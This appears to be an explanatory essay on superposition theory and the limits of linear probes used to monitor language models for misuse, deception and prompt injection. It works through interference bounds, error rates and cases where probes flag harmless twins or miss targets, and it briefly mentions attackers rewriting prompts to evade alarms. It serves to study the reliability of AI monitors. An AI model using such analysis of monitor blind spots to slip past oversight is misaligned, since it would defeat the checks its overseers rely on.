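# How reliably linear probes can read concepts from superposed activations

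## Concepts as directions, and what a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a small classifier that works on the internal state of a neural network. When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of d numbers, called the activation vector h, for every token (a word or a piece of one). The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the products to get a score. A high score counts as evidence that some concept is present, for example that the text is in French, that the user wants help with a cyberattack, or that the model's own answer is deceptive. The operator picks a threshold, and scores above it raise an alarm.

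Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes the activation vectors they read, and companies now use probes to monitor live products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed the misuse probes it runs on its Gemini models. The simplest design averages the probe's score over all the tokens of a prompt. Much of the work addresses overtriggering, their term for alarms on harmless traffic.

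Suppose such a monitor fires on a harmless conversation. Because the score is a single number, we can't tell from it whether a trace of the target concept pushed it over the threshold or a mixture of other concepts did so without any contribution from the target.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that probes trained to detect prompt injections reacted largely to the position in the conversation and the look of the text. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read. Kale and Vishwanath trained probes on six open models in the usual way, then scored each attack alongside its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the planted text. The probes had ranked attacks above harmless moments almost perfectly in the standard test, but at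 the default threshold they flagged a median 80% of the clean twins, and 98% of harmless notices that shared the attack's formatting.

In that case, most of the false alarms came from the training examples. Adding twins and look-alikes to the training data as harmless examples, with the same type of classifier, cut false alarms from 59% to 17% on twins and from 95% to 11% on look-alikes. Better examples may not remove the rest. A layer may hold more concepts than it has dimensions, and then every weighted sum of its activations picks up some concepts besides the one it is meant to read. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining 17% comes from this. Estimating that requires a model of how a layer stores concepts.

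### Features, sparsity and superposition

The model in general use comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. Its basic unit is the feature, a property of the input whose value the layer may encode. Elhage and colleagues said they were not confident in any definition of a feature. They considered three (any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron) and leaned towards the last. The first and loosest definition is enough for probing, because the person who builds a probe has already named the property.

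Each feature i has a representation vector aᵢ, a direction in the d-dimensional space of activations. When the feature is present with strength zᵢ, its coefficient, it adds zᵢ times aᵢ to the activation vector. With m features in all,

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ + r, or in short h = Az + r.

The matrix A holds the m representation vectors as its columns. The residual r contains noise and anything else in the activations that the sum does not capture. Only the step from features to activations is additive. Whether a text is sarcastic may depend on its words in a complicated way, but the model still applies as long as one direction represents "sarcastic".

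Most features are absent from most inputs. For example, few tokens refer to Martin Luther King (Elhage and colleagues). So although m may be enormous, only a small number k of the coefficients are nonzero on a given input. These k features are the active ones, and the set of them is the support. Suppose there are m = 1,000,000 features in d = 4,096 dimensions, with k = 100 features active at once, each with a coefficient of 1. This value of d is typical of language models, while m and k are illustrative.

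A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A million features can share it only if their representation vectors overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap between any two vectors can be small, because the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks adopt this arrangement on their own. They trained networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without a nonlinear output step never did this. That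 step, a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and with a suitable offset it also removes small positive errors. Overlapping the features was useful because the ReLU could remove some of the resulting errors, which a weighted sum alone cannot do. Elhage and colleagues said they knew little about how far large networks behave the same way.

### Signal, interference and residual

A linear probe for a target feature t has its own vector of weights, the probe vector b. Its score is the inner product ⟨b, h⟩, the sum of the entry-by-entry products. Putting the additive model in place of h splits the score into three parts:

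⟨b, h⟩ = zₜ⟨b, aₜ⟩ + Σ zⱼ⟨b, aⱼ⟩ + ⟨b, r⟩, where the sum runs over every feature j other than t.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call these parts signal, cross-talk and residual in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Cross-talk, more often called interference, depends on which other features are active and how much the probe vector overlaps with their representation vectors. An inactive feature contributes nothing, however large its overlap.

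The simplest probe, which engineers call a matched filter, uses the target's own representation vector as its weights, b = aₜ. If all representation vectors have length 1, a target with coefficient 1 contributes 1 to the score. Suppose the target is absent and 100 other features are active with coefficient 1, each with an overlap of 0.01. If all the overlaps are positive, they add up to 1, the same score as if the target were present alone. If half are positive and half negative, they cancel and the score is 0. Many small overlaps can therefore add up to a large error, depending on their signs.

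Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call interference positive when another feature raises the score and negative when it lowers it. In a monitor with a threshold, positive interference can cause a false alarm when the target is absent, and negative interference can cause a miss when the target is present. Vompa (2026) notes in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that all k active features interfere when the target is absent, but only the other k − 1 do when it is present.

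Vompa also gives the condition for a threshold to work, which is that the largest score interference produces for an absent feature must be below the smallest score of a present one. If the coefficient is 1 and interference never exceeds 0.3 in either direction, absent targets score at most 0.3 and present ones at least 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes. If interference can reach 0.6, absent targets score up to 0.6 and present ones as little as 0.4, and every threshold fails on some input. A weakly present target, with a coefficient of 0.5 for example, shrinks the gap further. Vompa states the condition for all the features of one input, but a monitor follows one feature across many inputs, so the same threshold has to separate present from absent on all of them. Rescaling an activation vector, as the normalisation steps inside language models do, doesn't help because it multiplies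 signal and interference by the same factor.

### Counting the errors

Four measures describe how well a thresholded probe performs, and a probe can do well on one and badly on another. The false-positive rate is the share of inputs without the target on which the probe fires. Recall is the share of inputs with the target on which it fires, and the miss rate is the share on which it doesn't. Precision is the share of the probe's alarms that are correct. Unlike the other three, precision depends on how common the target is. For example, a probe with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate might screen a million documents, 10,000 of which contain an attack. It would catch 9,500 attacks and raise 9,900 false alarms, for a precision of 49%. If only 1,000 of the documents contained an attack, the same probe would catch 950 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, and its precision would fall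 below 9%.

The fourth measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen input with the target scores above a randomly chosen input without it, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. Researchers report it more than any other figure, but it can make a probe look much better than it is. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold was set so that the probe fired on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%.

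A probe can have a high AUROC but low recall at a strict threshold. AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless inputs, and most harmless inputs score low enough to be ranked correctly. A strict threshold depends on the few harmless inputs with the highest scores, which barely affect that average. Interference from superposition that usually cancels but occasionally adds up will therefore leave AUROC almost unchanged while sharply reducing recall at the low false-positive rates a monitor needs.

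### Represented is weaker than readable

Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that linear representations make features "linearly accessible", because a neuron in the next layer can use a weighted sum to pick out the direction it needs in a single step. They also warned that checking whether an activation vector points the same way as known examples of deception could be misleading, since superposition gives unrelated features positive overlaps. They did not quantify this problem, which raises the question of how reliable linear probes are.

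Garg and colleagues define the two ideas separately and exactly. *Linear representation* means that a layer's activations h are a weighted sum of vectors a₁ to aₘ, where the weight zᵢ is the coefficient of feature i. *Linear accessibility* means that each feature i has one fixed probe vector bᵢ such that ⟨bᵢ, h⟩ differs from zᵢ by less than some tolerance ε on every input in a chosen set, usually all inputs with at most k active features. Linear representation does not imply linear accessibility, which needs many more dimensions as k grows. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) complain in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that researchers routinely conflate the two.

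A feature can be linearly represented even when no linear probe estimates it well. Shi and colleagues give about the smallest example, in which a single number h = z₁ − z₂ stores two features in opposite directions. Each feature is independently 1 on a small share p of inputs and 0 otherwise. The best linear estimate of either feature accounts for exactly half of its variance, however rare the features become. A decoder that takes the positive part of h for the first feature and the negative part for the second is wrong only when both are active, and for small p it accounts for nearly all of the variance. A poor linear estimate is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing from a layer.

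In this example, a threshold of 0.5 on h correctly detects whether the first feature is active, except on inputs where both features are active. Raising an alarm only requires detecting the feature, not estimating its coefficient, so the example is less of a problem for monitors than it looks.

A probe's success also doesn't prove that the layer gives its target a prominent direction. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) ran two hidden coordinates through an untrained network with random weights. At a width of about 100, a linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly. In wide networks of this kind, the coordinates explained only around a fifth of the variation in the activations; after training with a penalty on large weights, they explained over 99%. The paper studies vision models and simulations, but its argument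 is general. Given enough varied nonlinear functions of an input, some weighted sum of them will match almost any smooth target. This may not matter for a monitor, as long as the sum keeps working on new inputs, but it matters a great deal for inferring the vectors aᵢ from a probe's success.

### Two pictures in the plane

Overlap by itself does not defeat a linear probe. Garg and colleagues show this with two features in two dimensions, "cat" and "happy", whose representation vectors stand 60 degrees apart:

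a(cat) = (1/2, √3/2) and a(happy) = (1, 0).

The inner product of the two is 1/2. A matched filter for "cat" therefore gives a score of 0.5 to a happy text with no cat in it, and 1.5 to a text about a happy cat. But the probe vector need not equal the representation vector. Garg and colleagues choose

b(cat) = (0, 2/√3) and b(happy) = (1, −1/√3).

The cat probe is at right angles to the happy vector, so its score for that vector is 0, and its score for the cat vector is exactly 1. The happy probe scores 1 for the happy vector and 0 for the cat vector. Together, the probes read both features exactly, in any combination and at any strength.

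The cancellation amplifies random noise in the residual by about 15% compared with a matched filter, because the new probe vectors have a length of about 1.15. The amplification grows as the angle between two representation vectors shrinks, and at 10 degrees the probe needs a length of almost 6.

A probe vector in 4,096 dimensions can be at right angles to at most 4,095 independent directions, so it generally can't be at right angles to the directions of a million other features. Choosing all the probes together doesn't remove this limit. To read every feature perfectly, the matrix of overlaps between the m probe vectors and the m representation vectors would need ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Such a matrix has rank m, but vectors with d entries can only produce a matrix of rank d or less. When m exceeds d, some interference must therefore remain, and training a probe can at best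 change which features interfere.

For a case that no choice of probe can repair, Shi and colleagues place three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues had seen their toy networks settle into this triangle unprompted. Any two of the vectors have an inner product of −1/2. With coefficients of 1, three matched filters produce these scores:

| Active features | Activation vector | Scores for features 1, 2, 3 |
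|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

With up to two features active, a threshold of 0.25 classifies every case correctly, although the scores are already poor estimates of the coefficients. When all three are active, their vectors sum to zero, leaving the layer in the same state as when none are. No decoder, linear or nonlinear, can tell these two cases apart. Better weights corrected the mistake with "cat" and "happy", but they can't help here because the activations don't contain the information needed.

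### Recovering sparse vectors

The equation h = Az, with a million unknown coefficients in z and 4,096 measurements in h, has infinitely many solutions, and in general there is no way to tell which is right. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare this to the way many three-dimensional objects can cast the same two-dimensional shadow. Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies this problem when z is sparse.

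*Topics in Compressed Sensing* (Needell, 2009) explains why sparse vectors can be distinguished from relatively few measurements. If two different vectors, each with at most k active entries, produced the same measurements, their difference would have at most 2k active entries and A would map it to zero. So if A maps no nonzero vector of that kind to zero, every k-sparse vector produces different measurements, and in principle 2k measurements are enough for this. For k = 100, that is 200 measurements, far fewer than 4,096. In the triangle, any two representation vectors are independent, so the argument covers only one active feature at a time. Two active features with coefficients of 1 produce the same activation vector as the third with a coefficient of −1, and we can rule out the second reading only if we know that coefficients are never negative.

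Finding the sparse solution is the harder part. Trying every possible support would mean checking about 10⁴⁴² sets of 100 features, so practical methods use either basis pursuit or a greedy search. Basis pursuit finds the solution of h = Az whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. A standard optimisation routine can do this, and under suitable conditions on A the result is the sparse solution. Greedy methods pick the feature that best matches h, subtract its contribution, and repeat with what is left.

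Both routes are nonlinear. Once such a method has selected a support, it can compute weights suited to those features, so the weights differ from input to input. It also requires A, the full list of representation vectors, which nobody has for a real language model. A linear probe needs only labelled examples of a single concept, but it must apply the same 4,096 weights to every input, whichever hundred features are active.

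## Theory: when one fixed readout works on every sparse input

In a paper for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions a layer needs for all m features to be linearly accessible when a designer can freely choose the representation and probe vectors. The guarantee is worst-case, meaning that every probe's error must be below ε on every input with at most k active features and coefficients between −1 and 1.

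Their theorem gives two bounds:

- a number of dimensions d of order k² log m is enough;
- a number of order (k² / log k) · log(m/k) is necessary.

"Of order" means up to a constant factor, which here depends on ε but not on m or k. The two bounds differ by little more than a factor of log k. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the dimensions needed, whereas increasing the total number of features from a million to a trillion only doubles the first bound. The number of linearly readable features a layer can hold therefore grows exponentially with its width, as long as few are active together.

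Nonlinear recovery needs far fewer dimensions. In classical compressed sensing, basis pursuit recovers every coefficient exactly with d of order only k log(m/k), provided the matrix A is suitable. The usual condition, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain, is the restricted isometry property, which requires A to leave the length of every vector with at most 2k nonzero entries almost unchanged. This is stricter than requiring that A map no such nonzero vector to zero. A matrix of random Gaussian entries has the property with high probability when d is of order k log(m/k). Vompa adds that recovery tolerates noise if A changes squared lengths by less than about 41%, and that no method with comparable stability can work with d of a smaller order.

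Both guarantees cover every k-sparse input. The step from k to k² is the price of a readout that can't adapt to the support.

### Small overlaps, added up k times

The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses only matched filters. Every representation vector has length 1, and the coherence, μ, is the largest absolute overlap between any two of them. A matched filter's error is the interference from the other active features. This interference is a sum of at most k terms, each no larger than μ in size, so the error is at most kμ. Vectors with a coherence below ε/k therefore keep the error below ε.

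To show that such vectors exist, Garg and colleagues choose them by coin flips. Every entry of every vector is +1/√d or −1/√d, which makes each length exactly 1 and turns the overlap between two vectors into the average of d random signs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, puts the chance that one overlap exceeds μ in size at no more than 2·exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that *any* overlap exceeds μ is below m²·exp(−dμ²/2). This drops below 1 once d is larger than 4 ln m / μ². At that point some outcome of the coin flips must have the required coherence, and substituting ε/k for μ gives

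d = 4k² ln m / ε².

The square comes from a mismatch in rates. The permitted overlap shrinks like 1/k, but the overlaps of random directions shrink only like 1/√d.

In the running example, with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016. The largest overlap, which is the coherence, is much bigger because some of the 500 billion pairs overlap more by chance. By the formula, it is √(4 ln m / d), or about 0.12. A threshold of 0.5 is certain to work if k times the coherence is below 0.5, so here it is guaranteed to work with up to 4 active features.

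Covering inputs with 100 active features would require a coherence of 0.005, for which the formula gives 2.2 million dimensions. A layer that wide could give each of the million features its own dimension, with no interference. With k = 100 and ε = 0.5, the construction saves dimensions only above about 2.35 million features.

### How small the overlaps can get

A careful arrangement might do better than coin flips, but only up to a limit known as the Welch bound:

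μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

Shi and colleagues give a short proof that starts by putting all the overlaps in an m-by-m matrix, with ones on the diagonal. The vectors have only d entries, so this matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to m. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. This sum is at least m²/d, and it reaches that minimum when all d eigenvalues are equal. The diagonal contributes m to the sum, so the squares of the other m(m − 1) entries add up to at least m²/d − m. The largest squared overlap is at least the average of these squares, which gives the bound.

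For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.0156. Random directions have a root-mean-square overlap only 0.2% above this, so their average overlap can barely be improved. However, rare overlaps as large as 0.12 limit the simple certificate to 4 active features. If every overlap could be as small as the bound allows, the certificate would cover 32.

Sets of vectors that attain the bound are called equiangular tight frames, and all their overlaps have the same size. The triangle of three vectors at 120 degrees is the smallest interesting one. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, determined exactly how many active features such frames can handle. They consider matched filters, coefficients of 0 or 1, and a separate threshold for each feature. On this basis, a filter is right on every input with up to k active features exactly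 when

(its k largest positive overlaps) + (its k − 1 largest negative overlaps, without their signs) < 1,

where each bracket stands for a sum. The first sum is the highest score an absent target can reach, and the second is the most that other features can take away from a present one. In the triangle, all overlaps are −1/2, so the condition holds for two active features and fails for three, in agreement with the scores worked out earlier.

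For frames with more than d + 1 vectors, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that the limit is half of √(d(m − 1)/(m − d)), with some rounding. When m is much larger than d, this is about √d/2. The factor of one half arises because positive and negative overlaps are fairly evenly balanced for all but at most one vector of such a frame, so the worst inputs can involve both. In the running example, the limit would be 32. This is only a benchmark, because no real frame has exactly this size: 1/μ would have to be an odd integer, but it is 64.1.

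The guarantee for random Gaussian directions is weaker. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, with at least 90% probability, matched filters can handle on the order of √(d / log m) active features, and that the limit is at most of order √d. The constants leave a wide gap between these bounds. In the running example, the theorem guarantees success for 2 active features and rules it out only above 215.

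A typical feature's million overlaps roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/64. The seven largest positive overlaps and the six largest negative ones add up to about 0.93 in absolute value, and one more of each takes the sum past 1. By the exact criterion, a typical matched filter is therefore safe on every input with up to about 7 active features. The certificate gives 4 because it treats every interfering overlap as if it were the largest in the whole layer.

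### Why other probes don't do much better

These limits all apply to matched filters. As the "cat" and "happy" example showed, a probe vector that differs from the representation vector can cancel interference, so a lower bound for linear probes in general must hold for every choice of the two vectors.

Garg and colleagues show that probes can work even when the representation vectors are nearly parallel and each probe vector points in a very different direction from the representation vector it reads. Their example starts with nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁ to cₘ, a* and b*. The representation vectors are cᵢ + λa* and the probe vectors are cᵢ + λb*. With λ = 3, any two representation vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while each probe vector has a similarity of only 0.1 with its representation vector. The probes still work if the starting vectors are close enough to perpendicular,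 because the large shared parts, λa* and λb*, are then nearly perpendicular too. Such arrangements require long vectors, because if all lengths are close to 1 and the error is small, each probe vector must nearly coincide with its representation vector.

The proof therefore uses the matrix C of overlaps ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ between every probe vector and every representation vector, since finding two similar representation vectors would prove nothing about the probes. C has rank at most d, and its diagonal entries are within ε of 1 because each probe has to read its own feature when that feature is active alone.

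The aim is to find one probe whose overlap with each of at least 2k other features exceeds ε/k in absolute value. At least k of these overlaps must have the same sign. If an input contains just k such features, each with coefficient 1, the probe's score is more than ε from zero even though its target is absent, which breaks the guarantee.

The main tool is a theorem that the mathematician Noga Alon published in 2003. Take an n-by-n matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries smaller than η in size, where η lies between 1/√n and 1/2. Alon showed that its rank is at least of order log n / (η² log(1/η)). A matrix of low rank can't stay that close to the identity, so if d is too small, C must have an off-diagonal entry larger than ε/k. (Rescaling the rows takes care of diagonal entries that are not exactly 1.)

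That yields one interfering pair, but the proof requires 2k features that interfere with the same probe. To find them, Garg and colleagues apply Alon's theorem to submatrices of C. For any group of r = m/(4k + 1) features, they keep only the corresponding rows and columns. This submatrix still has rank at most d, so every group of that size contains an interfering pair.

The next step uses a graph with a point for each feature and a line between any two that interfere. Every group of r points has at least one line inside it, so Turán's theorem implies that the graph has at least m²/(2r) − m/2 lines, which equals 2km for this choice of r. Each line corresponds to at least one large entry in C. C therefore has at least 2km large entries in its m rows, so some row has at least 2k of them, and that row belongs to the probe needed for the proof.

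To avoid this outcome, d must be at least Alon's bound with η = ε/k and n = r, which is the theorem's (k² / log k) · log(m/k). The k² again comes from how small each overlap must be when k of them can add up.

### Thresholds, biases and activation functions

Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound applies to detecting whether a feature is active, which is all a monitor has to do, as to estimating its coefficient. The bound holds even when coefficients are restricted to 0 and 1, every feature has its own threshold, and each score only has to exceed its threshold exactly when the feature is active.

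The proof changes little. Scaling a probe and its threshold together doesn't change its decisions, so we can set each probe's overlap with its own feature to 1. When only the target is active, the score is 1 and the probe must detect it, so the threshold is below 1. If k other features have overlaps above 1/k, activating them together without the target pushes the score past 1 and causes a false alarm. The published proof covers this case explicitly. For negative overlaps, an input with no active features scores zero and must not be flagged, so the threshold is at least zero. If k − 1 other features have overlaps below −1/(k − 1), activating them with the target pulls the score below zero, and the probe misses the target.

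Adding a bias to the score only moves the threshold. A monotone activation function such as ReLU doesn't help either, because it never reverses the order of two scores. If a threshold on the function's output separates inputs with the target from inputs without it, some threshold on the raw score does too. ReLU reduced errors in the reconstructed coefficients in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, but a monitor that compares a score with a threshold already filters out low scores in a similar way.

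The result also applies to the standard sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes one weighted sum per entry and applies a function such as ReLU, so Vompa places it in the same linear regime as a probe. The theorem does not apply to decoders that work in several steps, such as basis pursuit. Garg and colleagues leave open how much a two-layer decoder would gain.

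### The figures of 920 and 20,000 dimensions

Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the gap with the same numbers as the running example, a million concepts of which 100 are active at once. They write that nonlinear recovery requires about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical width of 4,096 is therefore more than enough for nonlinear recovery but far too small for linear recovery.

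The two figures, 921 for k ln(m/k) and 20,000 for (k² / ln k) · ln(m/k), assume that every constant is 1. The formulas don't specify their constants or the base of their logarithms. With base 2, the first figure would be 1,329, while the second would stay the same. For the nonlinear method, 4,096 dimensions are enough if the constant in k ln(m/k) is below about 4.4.

A more serious problem for the linear figure is that Garg and colleagues prove their lower bound only for tolerances above k^1.5 · √5 / √m, because Alon's theorem doesn't allow overlaps that are too small for the size of the matrix. Here k^1.5 and √m are both 1,000, so the tolerance would have to exceed √5, or about 2.2. The lower bound is not useful at these values, because coefficients lie between −1 and 1 and a probe that always returns 0 is never off by more than 1.

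With a tolerance of 0.5, the result would apply only above 20 million features, or with at most 36 active features among a million. Garg and colleagues consider the condition unimportant because they have in mind a k of order log m. For a million features, the natural logarithm is about 14, and with 14 active features the condition requires only a tolerance above 0.12.

The comparison thus shows how the two requirements scale, but the 20,000 is not a bound. A simpler argument gives a bound without any condition on ε. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that the averaging behind the Welch bound works for any probe vectors, provided each probe is scaled to score 1 on its own feature. For a million features (m) in 4,096 dimensions (d), this implies that some probe's squared overlaps with the other features add up to at least m/d − 1, or 243.

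Suppose this probe, with some threshold, makes no mistakes on inputs with up to 100 active features. Then its 99 largest overlaps, ignoring signs, must add up to less than 1. Otherwise, its output with the target absent and the positively overlapping features among those 99 active would be at least as high as its output with the target present and the negatively overlapping ones active, and no threshold could separate the two. Under this restriction, the sum of the squares is largest when every overlap has size 1/99, and a million such squares add up to only 102, which is less than 243. So no arrangement of a million directions, with any linear probes and thresholds, detects every feature on every such input.

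The same calculation for other sizes gives a minimum width:

d ≥ m / (1 + (m − 1)/(k − 1)²), for m above k².

With a million features and 100 active, this is about 9,700 dimensions. Estimating coefficients of either sign to within 0.5 raises the minimum to about 37,700, because the 99 largest overlaps must then add up to less than 0.5. Barin-Pacela and colleagues are right that 4,096 dimensions are too few, but the minimum isn't 20,000 for either task. At a width of 4,096, the calculation rules out 66 or more active features but doesn't show that 65 are possible.

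The calculation also fills a gap in the proof of the theorem about thresholds. Garg and colleagues state the theorem for k below √m, which the running example satisfies, but their proof applies Alon's theorem to groups that must each contain more than k² features. For k = 100, that requires about 4 million features in total. Between k² and roughly 4k³ features, the width in their theorem is only of order k², and the simpler argument proves that.

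### One target instead of a million

The theorem covers all features at once, but a deception monitor needs to read only one. The theorem proves that some probe fails, but not which one. For example, a layer could reserve one of its 4,096 dimensions for deception and represent the other 999,999 features in the remaining 4,095. The deception probe would then be perfect, even though every lower bound above would still hold.

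Borobia and colleagues give the exact worst-case limit for a single feature, which they call its collision frontier. Suppose the target's vector equals a weighted sum of other representation vectors, with weights between −1 and 1. Moving the negative terms to the target's side leaves only other features on the opposite side. If the weights on each side add up to no more than k, counting 1 for the target, then some average of k-sparse inputs with the target has the same representation as an average of k-sparse inputs without it. Any linear probe gives both averages the same score, so it must misclassify at least one of those inputs.

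The frontier is the smallest k, not necessarily a whole number, at which this happens. In the triangle, the three vectors add up to zero, so one side of the equation has all three features and the other has none. The frontier is therefore 3, and a linear probe works with two active features but can't work with three. If the target has its own dimension, no such equation exists, so the frontier is infinite.

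A standard optimisation routine can compute the frontier if all the representation vectors are known. Borobia and colleagues did this for random directions, with twice as many features as dimensions. The lowest frontier of any feature was 3.2 in 50 dimensions, 4.4 in 100, 6.2 in 200 and 8.9 in 400. Across these four widths, the lowest frontier grows almost exactly in proportion to √d. So even the best linear probe for the worst-placed feature follows the same square-root law as Ivanitskiy and colleagues' matched filters.

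Borobia and colleagues also examined 40 published matrices, 24 of them dictionaries from sparse autoencoders and 16 taken from the weights of a language model. They treated the columns as representation vectors and calculated, for each matrix, a number of active features at which there is certain to be at least one feature that no linear probe can read. This number ranged from 13 to 45. For matrices of random directions with the same shape, it was higher in all 40 cases, by 4 to 40 features. The result concerns the worst feature of each matrix, and the feature a monitor targets may remain readable with many more active features.

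The other restriction is that the readout must work on every sparse input, so inputs that no text would produce count as much as common ones. This worst-case guarantee is appropriate when someone is searching for bad inputs, like an attacker who rewrites a prompt until it no longer triggers the alarm. But even the attacker can only activate features in combinations that some text produces.

On ordinary inputs, probes can succeed far beyond the guaranteed range. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with an equiangular tight frame of 50 vectors in 25 dimensions. By their theorem, matched filters on this frame are guaranteed to work for up to 3 active features. In the example, 6 are active, and a single threshold of 6/7 still picks out exactly those 6. For random supports, they prove that such frames can handle on the order of d / log m active features with high probability, instead of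 √d.

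## Theory: how often a probe errs on typical inputs

In the worst case, the active features are the ones with the largest overlaps of one sign, and their interference grows in proportion to k. In ordinary text, the content determines which features are active. If the content is unrelated to how the features overlap with the probe vector, about half of the overlaps are positive and half negative, and most of the interference cancels.

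### The size of typical interference

Suppose all representation vectors have length 1 and point in independent random directions. If we rotate the coordinates so that the target's vector lies along the first axis, its overlap with another vector is that vector's first entry. This entry is as likely to be positive as negative, so its mean is zero. The squares of the vector's d entries add up to 1 and all entries have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. A single overlap therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions.

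A matched filter's interference adds up these overlaps, each multiplied by the feature's coefficient zⱼ. The terms are independent with mean zero, so their variances add:

standard deviation of the interference = √(Σ zⱼ² / d).

If k interfering features all have a coefficient of 1, this equals √(k/d). In the running example (a million features, 4,096 dimensions, 100 active), it is 10/64, or 0.156.

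Errors of random sign partly cancel, so their sum typically grows as √k, where k is the number of active features. In the same way, someone who takes 100 steps, each forward or backward at random, typically ends up about 10 steps from the start. Doubling the number of active features raises the typical interference by only 41%, and a layer's width has to grow in proportion to k instead of k² to keep that interference constant.

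The sum of the squared coefficients is also roughly ‖h‖², the squared length of the activation vector h, because the active features' vectors are nearly at right angles. In the running example, ‖h‖ is 10, give or take about 1%. Typical interference is therefore about ‖h‖/√d. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove an exact version in *The Ball and the Box* for vectors with independent Gaussian entries, whose lengths are close to 1. The inactive features played no part in forming h, so their directions are still random relative to it. Given h, their scores are therefore independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of exactly ‖h‖/√d.

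We can therefore estimate the interference on a token from the length of its activation vector h, without knowing any of the features. If the target supplies a share s of the squared length of h, its signal is √(sd) times the standard deviation of the interference. In the running example, a target with coefficient 1 supplies 1% of the squared length, so its signal is 6.4 standard deviations.

### Error rates in the running example

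A threshold of 0.5 lies 3.2 standard deviations above zero. A normally distributed reading exceeds that level 0.07% of the time, so a probe for an absent feature fires on about one token in 1,450.

At the same rate, probes that detect a single concept fairly well give a poor list of all the features active on a token. If someone reads all million features, nearly 700 of the 999,900 inactive ones score above 0.5. Almost all of the 100 active features do too, so only about 13% of the features above 0.5 are active.

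If the operator instead sets the threshold so that 1% of inputs without the target raise an alarm, the threshold is 0.36. The probe then misses a target with coefficient 1 only about once in 50,000 times, but it misses one with coefficient 0.5 about 19% of the time. If the operator allows false alarms on only 0.1% of inputs without the target, the probe misses 46% of these weaker targets. The AUROC for the weaker targets is 0.988 at both thresholds.

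All of these rates change quickly with the number of active features:

| Active features | Standard deviation of interference | False-positive rate at threshold 0.5 | Spurious features among a million | Miss rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.110 | 0.0003% | 3 | practically zero |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.07% | 690 | 0.002% |
| 200 | 0.221 | 1.2% | 11,800 | 1.4% |
| 400 | 0.313 | 5.5% | 54,800 | 19% |

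The last column is for a target with coefficient 1. As the number of active features grows from 50 to 200, the interference only doubles, but the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold rises almost 4,000-fold. Predicting a real probe's error rate from this theory therefore requires a good estimate of k.

Noise in the residual has a similar effect to extra active features. If each of the 4,096 entries of h contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in a matched filter's score also has a standard deviation of 0.1, because the probe vector has length 1. This adds as much variance as 41 more active features and raises the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 from 0.07% to 0.35%.

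### Vompa's theorem: any input, random directions

Vompa turns the bell-curve estimate into a guarantee for reading all m features at once. First fix any set of at most k active features, and let their coefficients follow any distribution between −1 and 1 that doesn't depend on the directions. Then draw the m directions uniformly at random. The theorem says that matched filters recover every coefficient to within ε, with a failure probability of at most δ₁ + δ₂, if two conditions hold:

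d ≥ 2k · ln(2m/δ₁) / ((1 − α)²ε²)

σ ≤ √c · αε / √ln(2m/δ₂)

The first condition limits interference and the second limits noise. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the tolerance set aside for noise. The noise must be independent across the entries of h and have mean zero, and its tails must not be much heavier than a bell curve's. Its scale is σ. The constant c is the same for every layer, but the theorem doesn't give its value.

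The first condition comes from bounding how often interference is large. Vompa computes the average of every even power of an overlap and finds that none exceeds the corresponding average for a bell curve with variance 1/d. It follows that the interference on a given feature exceeds t in size with a probability of at most

2 · exp(−dt² / 2k).

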